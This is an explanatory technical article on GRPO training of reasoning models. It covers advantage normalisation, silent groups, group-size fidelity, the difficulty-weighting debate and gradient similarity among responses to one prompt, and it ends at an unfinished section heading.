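# Redundant samples, correlated gradients and full-sequence backpropagation in GRPO training of reasoning models

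## What does GRPO do in one training step?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and the company's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made it famous. The project's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, without first being trained to imitate written solutions. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, an overview of later refinements, describes GRPO as the optimiser behind most open-source reasoning models.

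During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 responses at a time, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. Standard GRPO computes a gradient through every token of every response. This training works, but whether it needs all of that computation is much less clear.

### From predicting tokens to earning rewards

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Reinforcement learning calls such a model a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing the next action, which here is a token. A *response* is one complete answer to a prompt, including the reasoning (papers also call it a rollout, completion or trajectory). Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.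 For a few thousand tokens that product is extremely small, so researchers work with its logarithm, the *log-probability*, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The *gradient* of a quantity measures how fast it rises or falls as each parameter changes. *Backpropagation* computes the gradient. A forward pass runs the text through the model's layers and stores intermediate values in memory. A backward pass then uses those values to work from the output back to the input.

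Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs only a problem and a way to check the final answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning needs written solutions for the model to copy. The *verifiable reward* is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a mathematics problem, DeepSeek's checker extracts the final answer from a specified place, such as a box, and compares it with the reference answer. For code, it runs test cases. Chatbot training more often uses a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences.

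The checker returns a number and no gradient. Nobody can differentiate "the boxed answer matches" with respect to a model's parameters. But nobody has to. The expected reward on a prompt $q$ is a sum over all possible responses $o$, each one's probability times its reward, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters $\theta$. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of that sum is itself an average over responses:

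$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_o R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) credits this step to a 1992 paper by Williams. The step lets a program use sampling to estimate a sum it cannot compute directly. The program draws some responses and computes the *score gradient* of each, which is the gradient of the response's log-probability and points in the direction that makes the response more likely. It then multiplies each score gradient by that response's reward and averages the products to get a *policy gradient*.

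This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on the prompt. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response doesn't change the estimate's average. This is because response probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so the score gradients average to zero, and so does their product with the baseline. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than expected. Policy-gradient methods for language models differ considerably in how they obtain the baseline.

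### The step in order

A GRPO step has two phases. In the *generation phase*, the training program freezes a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and samples $G$ responses from it for each prompt. These responses are the prompt's *group*, $G$ is the *group size*, and the number of different prompts in the step is the *prompt batch*, $B$. The policy generates each response one token at a time, and training systems usually run this phase on specialised inference software.

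Suppose $G = 8$ and the checker finds two correct responses. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. GRPO takes the group's own mean as the baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The mean reward is 0.25, which is also an estimate of the policy's success rate on this prompt. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}=0.433$, so each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each incorrect one gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero because the mean was subtracted. Rewards of 1 and −1, as used in *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, would give the same advantages, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. If all eight responses had been correct, or all eight wrong,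 every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

GRPO computes one advantage for each response and assigns it unchanged to every token. If one of the correct responses is 400 tokens long, all 400 get 1.73, including the restatement of the question and any false start later corrected. If an incorrect response contains 300 tokens of sound reasoning followed by a dropped minus sign, the sound reasoning gets −0.58, just as the error does. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a variant that scored each reasoning step separately, but the later recipes discussed here use a single score for the whole response.

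In the *update phase* the program runs the responses through the model again, forwards and backwards, and changes the parameters. It often makes several updates from one batch of responses, so after the first of them the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the text. GRPO keeps track of the drift with a *probability ratio*, also called the importance ratio, for each token $t$ of each response $i$:

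$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the current parameters give to the token, with the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response as context. The denominator is the probability it had when the frozen policy sampled it. A ratio of 1 means no change. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

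$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

The expectation is over prompts and the responses sampled for them, and $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens. The inner sum averages over the tokens of one response, and the outer sum averages over the responses in the group. The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit.

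Clipping comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that reusing a batch for several updates without such a limit often produced destructively large changes to the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to move further in a direction that already looks good, while still allowing mistakes to be corrected. For example, if the probability of a token in one of the correct responses has risen from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3. With their suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the unclipped term is $1.3\times1.73=2.25$ and the clipped term is $1.2\times1.73=2.08$. The minimum is 2.08, a constant, so the gradient for this token is zero and its term stops pushing the probability up. If the same rise happens to a token in an *incorrect* response, the unclipped term is −0.75 and the clipped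 term is −0.69. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient is not zero and pushes the probability back down.

Recipes use different clipping limits. *DAPO* points out that at $\varepsilon=0.2$ a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token with probability 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit of 1.08 is above 1. It raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 to give rare tokens more room to rise. *DeepSeek-R1* set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in its first reinforcement learning stage and warned that low values cut off the gradient for a significant number of tokens.

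The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is an optional penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for differing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The estimate is $x-\log x-1$, where $x=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the token. It is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

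Many recent recipes set $\beta$ to zero. *DAPO* drops the penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from where it started anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposes a variant named Dr. GRPO, argues that a learned reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, but a rule that compares answers doesn't have this limit, so the model doesn't need to stay close to where it started. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use.

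*(Correction: the sentence above about Dr. GRPO contains a garbled phrase. It should read "gives a different reason: a learned reward model is accurate only near the text that it learned from, whereas a rule that compares answers has no such region to stay inside.")*

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the objective, and an optimiser moves the parameters a small distance along it. At the first update, every ratio is 1 and no clipping occurs. The advantage is the same for all tokens of a response, so it factors out of the sum over tokens, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. Each response's *signed contribution* is its score gradient times its advantage, and the gradient for this update, without the penalty, is the average of these contributions. In the example, if the responses are equally long, that average is 0.433 times the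 difference between the mean score gradient of the two correct responses and that of the six incorrect ones, up to a constant for length.

Because of the factor $1/|o_i|$, a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives a quarter of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this encourages long wrong answers, and Dr. GRPO removes the factor along with the division by the standard deviation. *DAPO* instead averages over all tokens in the group.

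The published settings vary widely:

| Recipe | Responses per prompt | Responses per generation phase | Updates per generation phase | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 64 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.04 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 16 | 8,192 | 16 | 0.001 |
| *DAPO* | 16 | 8,192 | 16 | none |

*DeepSeek-R1* counts each parameter update as a step, so one of its generation phases covers 16 steps in that paper's sense.

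### What replaced the critic

PPO gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that reads a partial response and predicts the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* identifies two problems with the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation, and it must learn a prediction for every token even though only the last one receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes the prediction even harder, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

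The evidence that GRPO also learns *better* is thin. DeepSeek compared GRPO and PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any token. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much PPO's advantage relies on the critic's intermediate predictions. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of $\lambda=0.95$, but came close to it at $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, PPO's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the critic provides little more than the group mean, which GRPO computes without a separate model. The case for GRPO is mostly that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to tune.

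RLOO also uses a group mean, but it compares each response with the mean of the *other* responses. For a correct response in the example, that gives $1-1/7=0.857$ instead of 0.75. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, shows that RLOO's value is always $G/(G-1)$ times GRPO's, as long as neither method divides by the standard deviation.

Computing the group mean doesn't require a second network, but it does require the model to answer the same prompt repeatedly. PPO typically samples one response per prompt, according to Wolfe, so a batch of 512 responses can cover 512 different prompts. With sixteen responses per prompt, the same batch covers only 32. GRPO replaces the computation of training a critic with that of repeated sampling, and each additional response must be generated and then backpropagated through.

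Because of that arrangement, many responses in a group may be redundant. *BPPO* (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. Gradients were much more similar between two correct responses, or two incorrect ones, than between a correct and an incorrect response. *SALT* (2026) reports that contributions within GRPO groups strongly cancel each other and that the resulting updates occupy few independent directions. If many responses are redundant, a smaller group might work nearly as well and would reduce computation in both phases.

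Many tokens may also need no gradient. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Needed* that much of a long response is mechanical continuation, such as filling in algebra, while a few decisions steer the outcome. Their method matched ordinary GRPO on mathematics benchmarks while using as few as half of the tokens in the update. The savings are limited to the update phase, because the model must still finish each response before the checker can score it.

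## How much learning signal does one group of responses carry?

In the example of eight responses with two correct, the update was the difference between two mean score gradients multiplied by 0.433, the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the multiplier equals the standard deviation of the rewards for every group with 0/1 rewards. They use this result to work out how often a group contributes nothing and how large a group has to be.

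### The group-standard-deviation identity

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, with $0<k<G$. Assume the responses are sampled with the current parameters, so every probability ratio is 1, and ignore the KL penalty and the division by response length. Let $s_i$ be the score gradient of response $i$, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the mean score gradients of the correct and incorrect responses.

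The mean reward is $k/G$. The variance of a set of 0s and 1s is its mean times one minus its mean, so the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The advantage can take only two values, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones:

$$\hat A_+=\frac{1-k/G}{\sigma}=\frac{G-k}{G\sigma},\qquad \hat A_-=\frac{-k/G}{\sigma}=-\frac{k}{G\sigma}$$

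The update $g$ is the average of the signed contributions. The score gradients of the correct responses add up to $k\bar s_+$ and those of the incorrect responses to $(G-k)\bar s_-$, so

$$g=\frac{k\hat A_+}{G}\,\bar s_+ +\frac{(G-k)\hat A_-}{G}\,\bar s_-$$

Once the two advantages are filled in, the coefficients of $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ have the same size and opposite signs. That size is $k(G-k)/G^2$, which is the variance $\sigma^2$, divided by $\sigma$. The result is the identity:

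$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

The proof doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has. This formula for the GRPO update appeared slightly earlier, in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025).

For a group of eight it gives:

| Correct responses ($k$) | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Multiplier $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
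| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A group with $k=0$ or $k=8$ is a *silent group*. Its standard deviation is zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. A group with one success in eight gets two-thirds of the multiplier of an even split.

The size of the update depends on the length of $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ as well as on the multiplier. Bay and Yearick call $\sigma$ the length of the gradient, but that is true only if this difference has length 1, as it does in the one-parameter model they use for most of their analysis. In a language model, the difference varies from prompt to prompt. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive the large-group version of the formula in *Goldilocks RL* and warn about this. They prove only an upper bound. If no token's score gradient is longer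 than $B$ and no response has more than $T$ tokens, the update is at most $2BT\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This bound is very loose for responses of several thousand tokens.

### How often is a group silent?

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ and the responses are independent, all $G$ are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The silent-group rate is the sum:

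$$P(\text{silent})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 66% | 44% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time gives no learning signal as often as one it solves 5% of the time. Eight responses are plenty for a prompt that the model solves about half the time, but at 5%, even sixteen responses give no signal almost half the time.

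*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) reports an extreme case from training a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the model tended to leave the answer tags empty, and its success rate was 0.08%. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight are all wrong, so a 200-step run would have gone through 6,400 groups to find about 40 useful ones. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups would be useful according to the formula.

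That last figure is optimistic because it treats every question as equally hard. The silent-group rate is lowest at $p=0.5$ and curves upwards on both sides, so a mixture of easy and hard questions produces more silent groups than a set of equally hard questions with the same average success rate. By the end of training, the model solved about half of the held-out questions when sampling. If it had solved every training question half the time, fewer than one group in a hundred would have been silent. Hou reports that in the last batch, 14 of 32 groups were silent in one run and 11 of 32 in the other. Two batches give only a rough estimate, but the sampling error is far too small to explain the gap.

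Bay and Yearick make the same calculation on a much larger scale with Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems for reinforcement learning. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) built the collection and had Llama-3.1-8B generate 64 responses to each problem. Bay and Yearick took the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems, put each one into the formula as if it were the true $p$, and averaged the results. They found that 59% of groups would be silent at $G=4$, 44% at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and still 17% at $G=64$.

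They also estimated the share of silent groups without the formula, by drawing groups directly from the 64 recorded responses, and got 43% at $G=8$ and 30% at $G=16$. These estimates are better because eight responses picked at random from the 64 are as good as eight fresh ones. The formula relies on a solve rate measured on 64 responses, which has sampling error, and because the formula is convex, that error makes it overestimate the share of silent groups on average.

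The Big-Math figure describes one fixed model on one collection, so it doesn't apply to GRPO in general. More of the problems would be trivial for a stronger model. The collection also has fewer very hard problems than its sources did, because Albalak and colleagues had removed problems from several of them when neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Llama-3.1-405B ever found the reference answer. Bay and Yearick overstate their case when they call the 11.2% of prompts with 0 or 64 recorded successes silent at every group size. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 tries, and a larger group would sometimes include one.

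A silent group takes as much compute to generate as any other. A program can skip it in the update phase, as Hou's does, without losing any reward signal, though with a KL penalty the group would still contribute the penalty's gradient. *DAPO* also samples other prompts to replace the silent ones, which requires more generation.

### Fidelity and the group-size law

A mixed group can still give a smaller update than a very large group would. As $G$ grows, $k/G$ settles at $p$ and the multiplier settles at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Bay and Yearick define *fidelity* as the average multiplier at group size $G$, silent groups included, divided by this limit:

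$$\varphi(G,p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom Gk p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

A fidelity of 0.95 means that the average update is 95% as large as it would be with unlimited responses. The definition comes from the one-parameter model, but it also applies to language models. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that for any policy, the average GRPO update on a prompt points along $\nabla p$, the gradient of the success rate. The group size affects only the length of this average update, which is what fidelity measures.

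To get a rule of thumb, Bay and Yearick expand the function $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ around $\mu=p$, where $\mu$ stands for the observed share $k/G$. The function bends downwards, so random variation in $k/G$ lowers its average. Its second derivative is $-\tfrac14(p(1-p))^{-3/2}$ and the variance of $k/G$ is $p(1-p)/G$. Half the product of the two, as a fraction of the limit, is a loss of $1/(8Gp(1-p))$. Setting that equal to a tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ gives the group-size law:

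$$G\approx\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

For 95% fidelity at $p=0.5$, the law gives 10 responses and the exact sum gives 11. At $p=0.05$, the law gives 53 and the exact sum gives 69.

The approximation gets worse when $p$ is near 0 or 1 because it assumes that $k/G$ stays close to $p$. With $p=0.05$ and eight responses, two-thirds of groups have no successes, so their multiplier is zero. The approximation gives a fidelity of 0.67, while the true value is 0.54. With two responses, it gives an impossible value of −0.32, while the true value is 0.22.

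Fidelity compares only average updates and doesn't measure their noise, so a method can have the right average while every single update is far off. At $p=0.5$, going from 11 responses to 51 raises fidelity only from 95% to 99%, but if the responses were independent, it would also cut the variance of the update to about a fifth. The 11-response figure is therefore not a recommendation to sample 11, and the best $G$ for a fixed budget depends on factors that fidelity leaves out.

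For a single prompt, low fidelity only shortens the average step, which a higher learning rate would fix. It matters when prompts differ in success rate. At $G=8$, a prompt the model solves half the time gets 93% of its large-group update, while one it solves 5% of the time gets 54%, so the harder prompt has less influence than it would under the large-group weighting. Whether this is worth correcting depends on whether the large-group weighting is a good one.

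### What changes without the division

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide the advantage by $\sigma$, so the advantage is $R_i-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. This multiplies the GRPO update by $\sigma$, giving $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. In a group of eight, the multiplier $\sigma^2$ is 0.109 for one success and 0.25 for an even split. The multiplier for one success is therefore 44% of that for an even split, compared with 66% under GRPO.

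The average of $\sigma^2$ is exactly $\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$, so a finite group shrinks the average update by the same fraction at every difficulty, and adjusting the learning rate can correct for this. The group-size law comes from GRPO's division by $\sigma$. Dr. GRPO omits that division, so a prompt with a 5% success rate doesn't need 69 responses to get its proper average weight. It may well need them for other reasons, since most small groups on that prompt have identical rewards and give no learning signal under either method.

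RLOO removes even the constant factor. With $b_i$ as its baseline, the mean reward of the other responses, the group's total reward is $R_i+(G-1)b_i$, and so

$$R_i-\mu=R_i-\frac{R_i+(G-1)b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

The group mean includes each response's own reward, so GRPO and Dr. GRPO subtract part of each reward from itself. RLOO doesn't, and its average update is exactly $\nabla p$ for any group of two or more responses.

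The dispute over dividing by $\sigma$ concerns groups larger than three, because in groups of two or three the division only rescales all the updates by the same factor. Every mixed group of two has $\sigma=0.5$, and every mixed group of three has $\sigma=0.471$.

### Difficulty bias or useful weighting?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the effect of the division a question-level difficulty bias, because it gives too much weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In *DisCO*, which proposes a replacement for GRPO's objective, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead criticize GRPO for giving these questions too little weight.

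Both are describing the same update in different units. On average the score gradient of a correct response is $\nabla p/p$ and that of an incorrect response is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The difference between them is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$, which gives

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\mathbb{E}[\bar s_+-\bar s_-]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

As a weight on the contrast between right and wrong responses, GRPO's factor is smallest at the extremes. As a weight on improvements in the success rate, it is largest there. Each rule also amounts to climbing a different function of $p$ when groups are large. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived the one for GRPO, and Davis and Recht added the one for division by the variance:

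| Rule | Weight on the contrast | Weight on $\nabla p$ | Function of $p$ it climbs | Weight on $\nabla p$ at 5%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division (Dr. GRPO, RLOO) | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | $p$ | 1.0 |
| Divide by standard deviation (GRPO) | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2.3 |
| Divide by variance | 1 | $1/(p(1-p))$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 5.3 |

All three functions rise with $p$, so a model flexible enough to solve every prompt would have the same optimum under any of them. The choice of function affects which prompts improve first and, if the model can't solve them all, which remain unsolved. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the rescalings to plain accuracy. They compare the choice to that of a loss function for classification, where the best option depends on the task.

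Li and colleagues tested the variant with no weight on the contrast, which corresponds to dividing by the variance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way quickly reached a higher share of fully solved questions and a lower share of never-solved ones than with ordinary GRPO. This is some evidence for giving more weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. By their formula, Dr. GRPO makes the imbalance worse, not better as they maintain, because $p(1-p)$ falls off faster than its square root as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

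Bay and Yearick find from the multipliers alone that Big-Math problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. Most of that difference disappears at $G=8$, because so many of the groups from these problems produce no learning signal. In their simulation, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the main theoretical defence of dividing by the standard deviation. Gradient methods can safely take longer steps where the objective is flatter, and the paper shows that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. The objective is therefore flat for prompts with success rates near 0 or 1, and the division lengthens the steps on them. The proof gives GRPO a better guaranteed convergence rate than the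 undivided update if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4. It also assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy, one correct response per prompt and prompts that don't interfere with one another, so the result suggests but doesn't establish that the division helps in real runs.

The experiments don't settle the question either. Ge and colleagues found that the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, but they found no statistically significant difference between the normalisation schemes at 7 billion parameters. In Hou's runs, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds after 80 steps, against 52.6% for the standard method. Its average advantage of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the seeds. The original Dr. GRPO experiments don't isolate the effect of the division, because they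 removed the length factor at the same time.

Bay and Yearick's own test is a simulation without a language model. Each of 6,000 prompts has a single parameter that sets its success rate, with starting values drawn from the Big-Math solve rates. Over 150 steps at $G=8$, the share of silent groups closely followed the formula ($R^2=0.999$). This mostly confirms the arithmetic, since the simulated responses are independent draws, as the formula assumes. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. Step size could explain some of this gap, because $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, so Dr. GRPO's steps are at most half as long as GRPO's at the same learning rate. The simulation also can't show whether extra weight on hard problems helps or harms the rest, because no two prompts share a parameter. Bay and Yearick say the natural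 next test is a full language-model run that logs silent groups and update sizes by difficulty.

The division can matter much more when the reward isn't a single 0 or 1. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, 0% of the model's outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under standard GRPO, averaged over five runs. But in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), where the model has to predict the probability of a random event, the division biased the advantages and made the model overconfident.

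## How similar are the gradients of responses to the same prompt?

The multiplier $\sigma$ depends on how many responses are correct, not on what they contain. Several research teams have compared the gradients of individual responses to find out how much the responses in a group duplicate one another.

The basic measure of similarity between two score gradients is their inner product, $s_i\cdot s_j$. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $s_j$ makes response $j$ more probable and changes the log-probability of response $i$ by about $\eta\,(s_i\cdot s_j)$. Raising the probability of either response therefore raises the other's if the inner product is positive and lowers it if the inner product is negative. Dividing the inner product by the product of the two gradients' lengths gives their *cosine*, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they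 point in opposite directions.

### The average overlap in theory

The sign of the expected inner product follows from the mean score gradients, which are $\nabla p/p$ for correct responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ for incorrect ones. The first value holds because $\nabla p$ is the average of reward times score gradient, and incorrect responses contribute nothing to it because their reward is 0. The second holds because the score gradients of all responses average to zero. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, prove an equivalent relation and call the difference between the two means the gradient gap.

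Their analysis concerns the means, but a comparison of individual responses takes only one more step. For two independent draws, the expected inner product is the inner product of their means:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i\cdot s_j]=\begin{cases}\|\nabla p\|^2/p^2 & \text{both correct}\\[2pt] \|\nabla p\|^2/(1-p)^2 & \text{both incorrect}\\[2pt] -\|\nabla p\|^2/\big(p(1-p)\big) & \text{one of each}\end{cases}$$

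So unless $\nabla p$ is zero, the log-probability gradients of two correct or two incorrect responses have a positive inner product on average, while those of a correct and an incorrect response have a negative one. The average inner product within a class is larger for the rarer class. At a success rate of 10%, it is 81 times as large for two correct responses as for two incorrect ones.

A model with only four possible answers shows how this works. Each answer has one adjustable score, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: 0.4 and 0.1 for the two correct answers, 0.3 and 0.2 for the two incorrect ones. The score gradient of an answer is a 1 in its own position minus the list of probabilities. For the first correct answer that gives (0.6, −0.1, −0.3, −0.2), and for the second (−0.4, 0.9, −0.3, −0.2). Among correct draws the first answer appears 80% of the time, so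 their mean is (0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −0.2). The mean of the incorrect draws is exactly the negative of this. The squared length of either one is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.30, which gives the expected inner products:

| Pair of draws | Mean inner product | Mean cosine | Mean inner product after multiplying by the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | +0.30 | +0.59 | +0.30 |
| Both incorrect | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
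| One of each | −0.30 | −0.48 | +0.30 |

The last column describes the gradients after each is multiplied by its response's advantage. When half the responses are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1, so the cosine between a correct and an incorrect response changes sign. Raising the probability of the correct response and lowering that of the incorrect one then move the parameters in roughly the same direction. A published cosine for such a pair can therefore have opposite meanings, depending on whether the researchers multiplied by the advantage first.

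The example also shows that two answers don't have similar gradients just because both are correct. The gradients of the two different correct answers have an inner product of −0.20, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of the other. The positive average comes entirely from the 68% of correct pairs in which the model drew the same answer twice. A language model almost never writes the same long solution twice, but it uses the same parameters for every solution, so the gradients of two solutions that take the same steps in different words may overlap much as those of a repeated answer do.

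The derivation is exact only if the program samples from the same distribution that it differentiates and doesn't divide the gradients by response length. GRPO's factor $1/|o_i|$ changes the average gradient from zero to the gradient of the expected value of $1/|o|$, which points towards shorter responses. Sampling at a temperature below 1 can have a similar effect if the program differentiates the probabilities at temperature 1. Sampling then favours the most probable tokens, so the responses' gradients share a push towards more confident predictions. The gradients of correct and incorrect responses both contain such a shared component on average, and if it is large enough, their inner product can turn positive.

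The derivation also doesn't determine the size of the cosine. A long response contains thousands of token choices that may have little to do with whether its answer is right, and each one adds to the norm of the score gradient. The average cosine can therefore be positive but very close to zero.

### A first measurement, and its ambiguities

The pattern that *BPPO* reports seems to confirm this. The researchers sampled groups of sixteen responses to grade-school problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, at temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. For each response, they kept only the $K$ largest entries of the gradient, with $K$ ranging from 10 to 100,000, and computed cosines between the shortened vectors. They then divided the average cosine for each type of pair by the average cosine between responses to *different* prompts. At all three temperatures, this ratio was high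 for two correct responses and for two incorrect ones, and negative for a correct response paired with an incorrect one.

But we can't tell how large the cosines are from their ratio alone. A ratio of 10 could come from cosines of 0.5 within a prompt and 0.05 between prompts, which would make responses to the same prompt largely interchangeable, or from 0.01 and 0.001, which would make them almost unrelated. Score gradients average to zero for every prompt, so under the derivation's assumptions the expected inner product between gradients from different prompts is exactly zero. If the average cosine between prompts, which is the ratio's denominator, is also close to zero, even a weak similarity within a prompt will give a large ratio.

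It is also unclear whether the gradients include the advantage, because the paper refers to both gradients and update directions. The negative ratio for mixed pairs matches the prediction if these are score gradients, which exclude the advantage, but contradicts it if they are signed contributions, for which the predicted ratio is positive. The cosine between two correct or two incorrect responses to a prompt is the same either way, because their advantages have the same sign. The ratios can still differ, because the average between prompts includes pairs whose advantages have opposite signs.

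*BPPO* also projects the gradients of 128 responses to a single prompt onto the directions in which they vary most, and finds structure that depends on correctness. This doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because either kind of gradient could produce that structure. Score gradients would separate by correctness if the prediction holds. Signed contributions would also separate if all the responses shared a common component, because the advantages would give it opposite signs for correct and incorrect responses. Even the largest $K$ covers less than 0.01% of the model's parameters, so the similarity of the full gradients could be quite different.

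The safest conclusion from this experiment is that responses of the same class resemble each other more than responses to different prompts do. Determining how much they overlap in absolute terms requires another kind of measurement.

### How many directions does a group contain?

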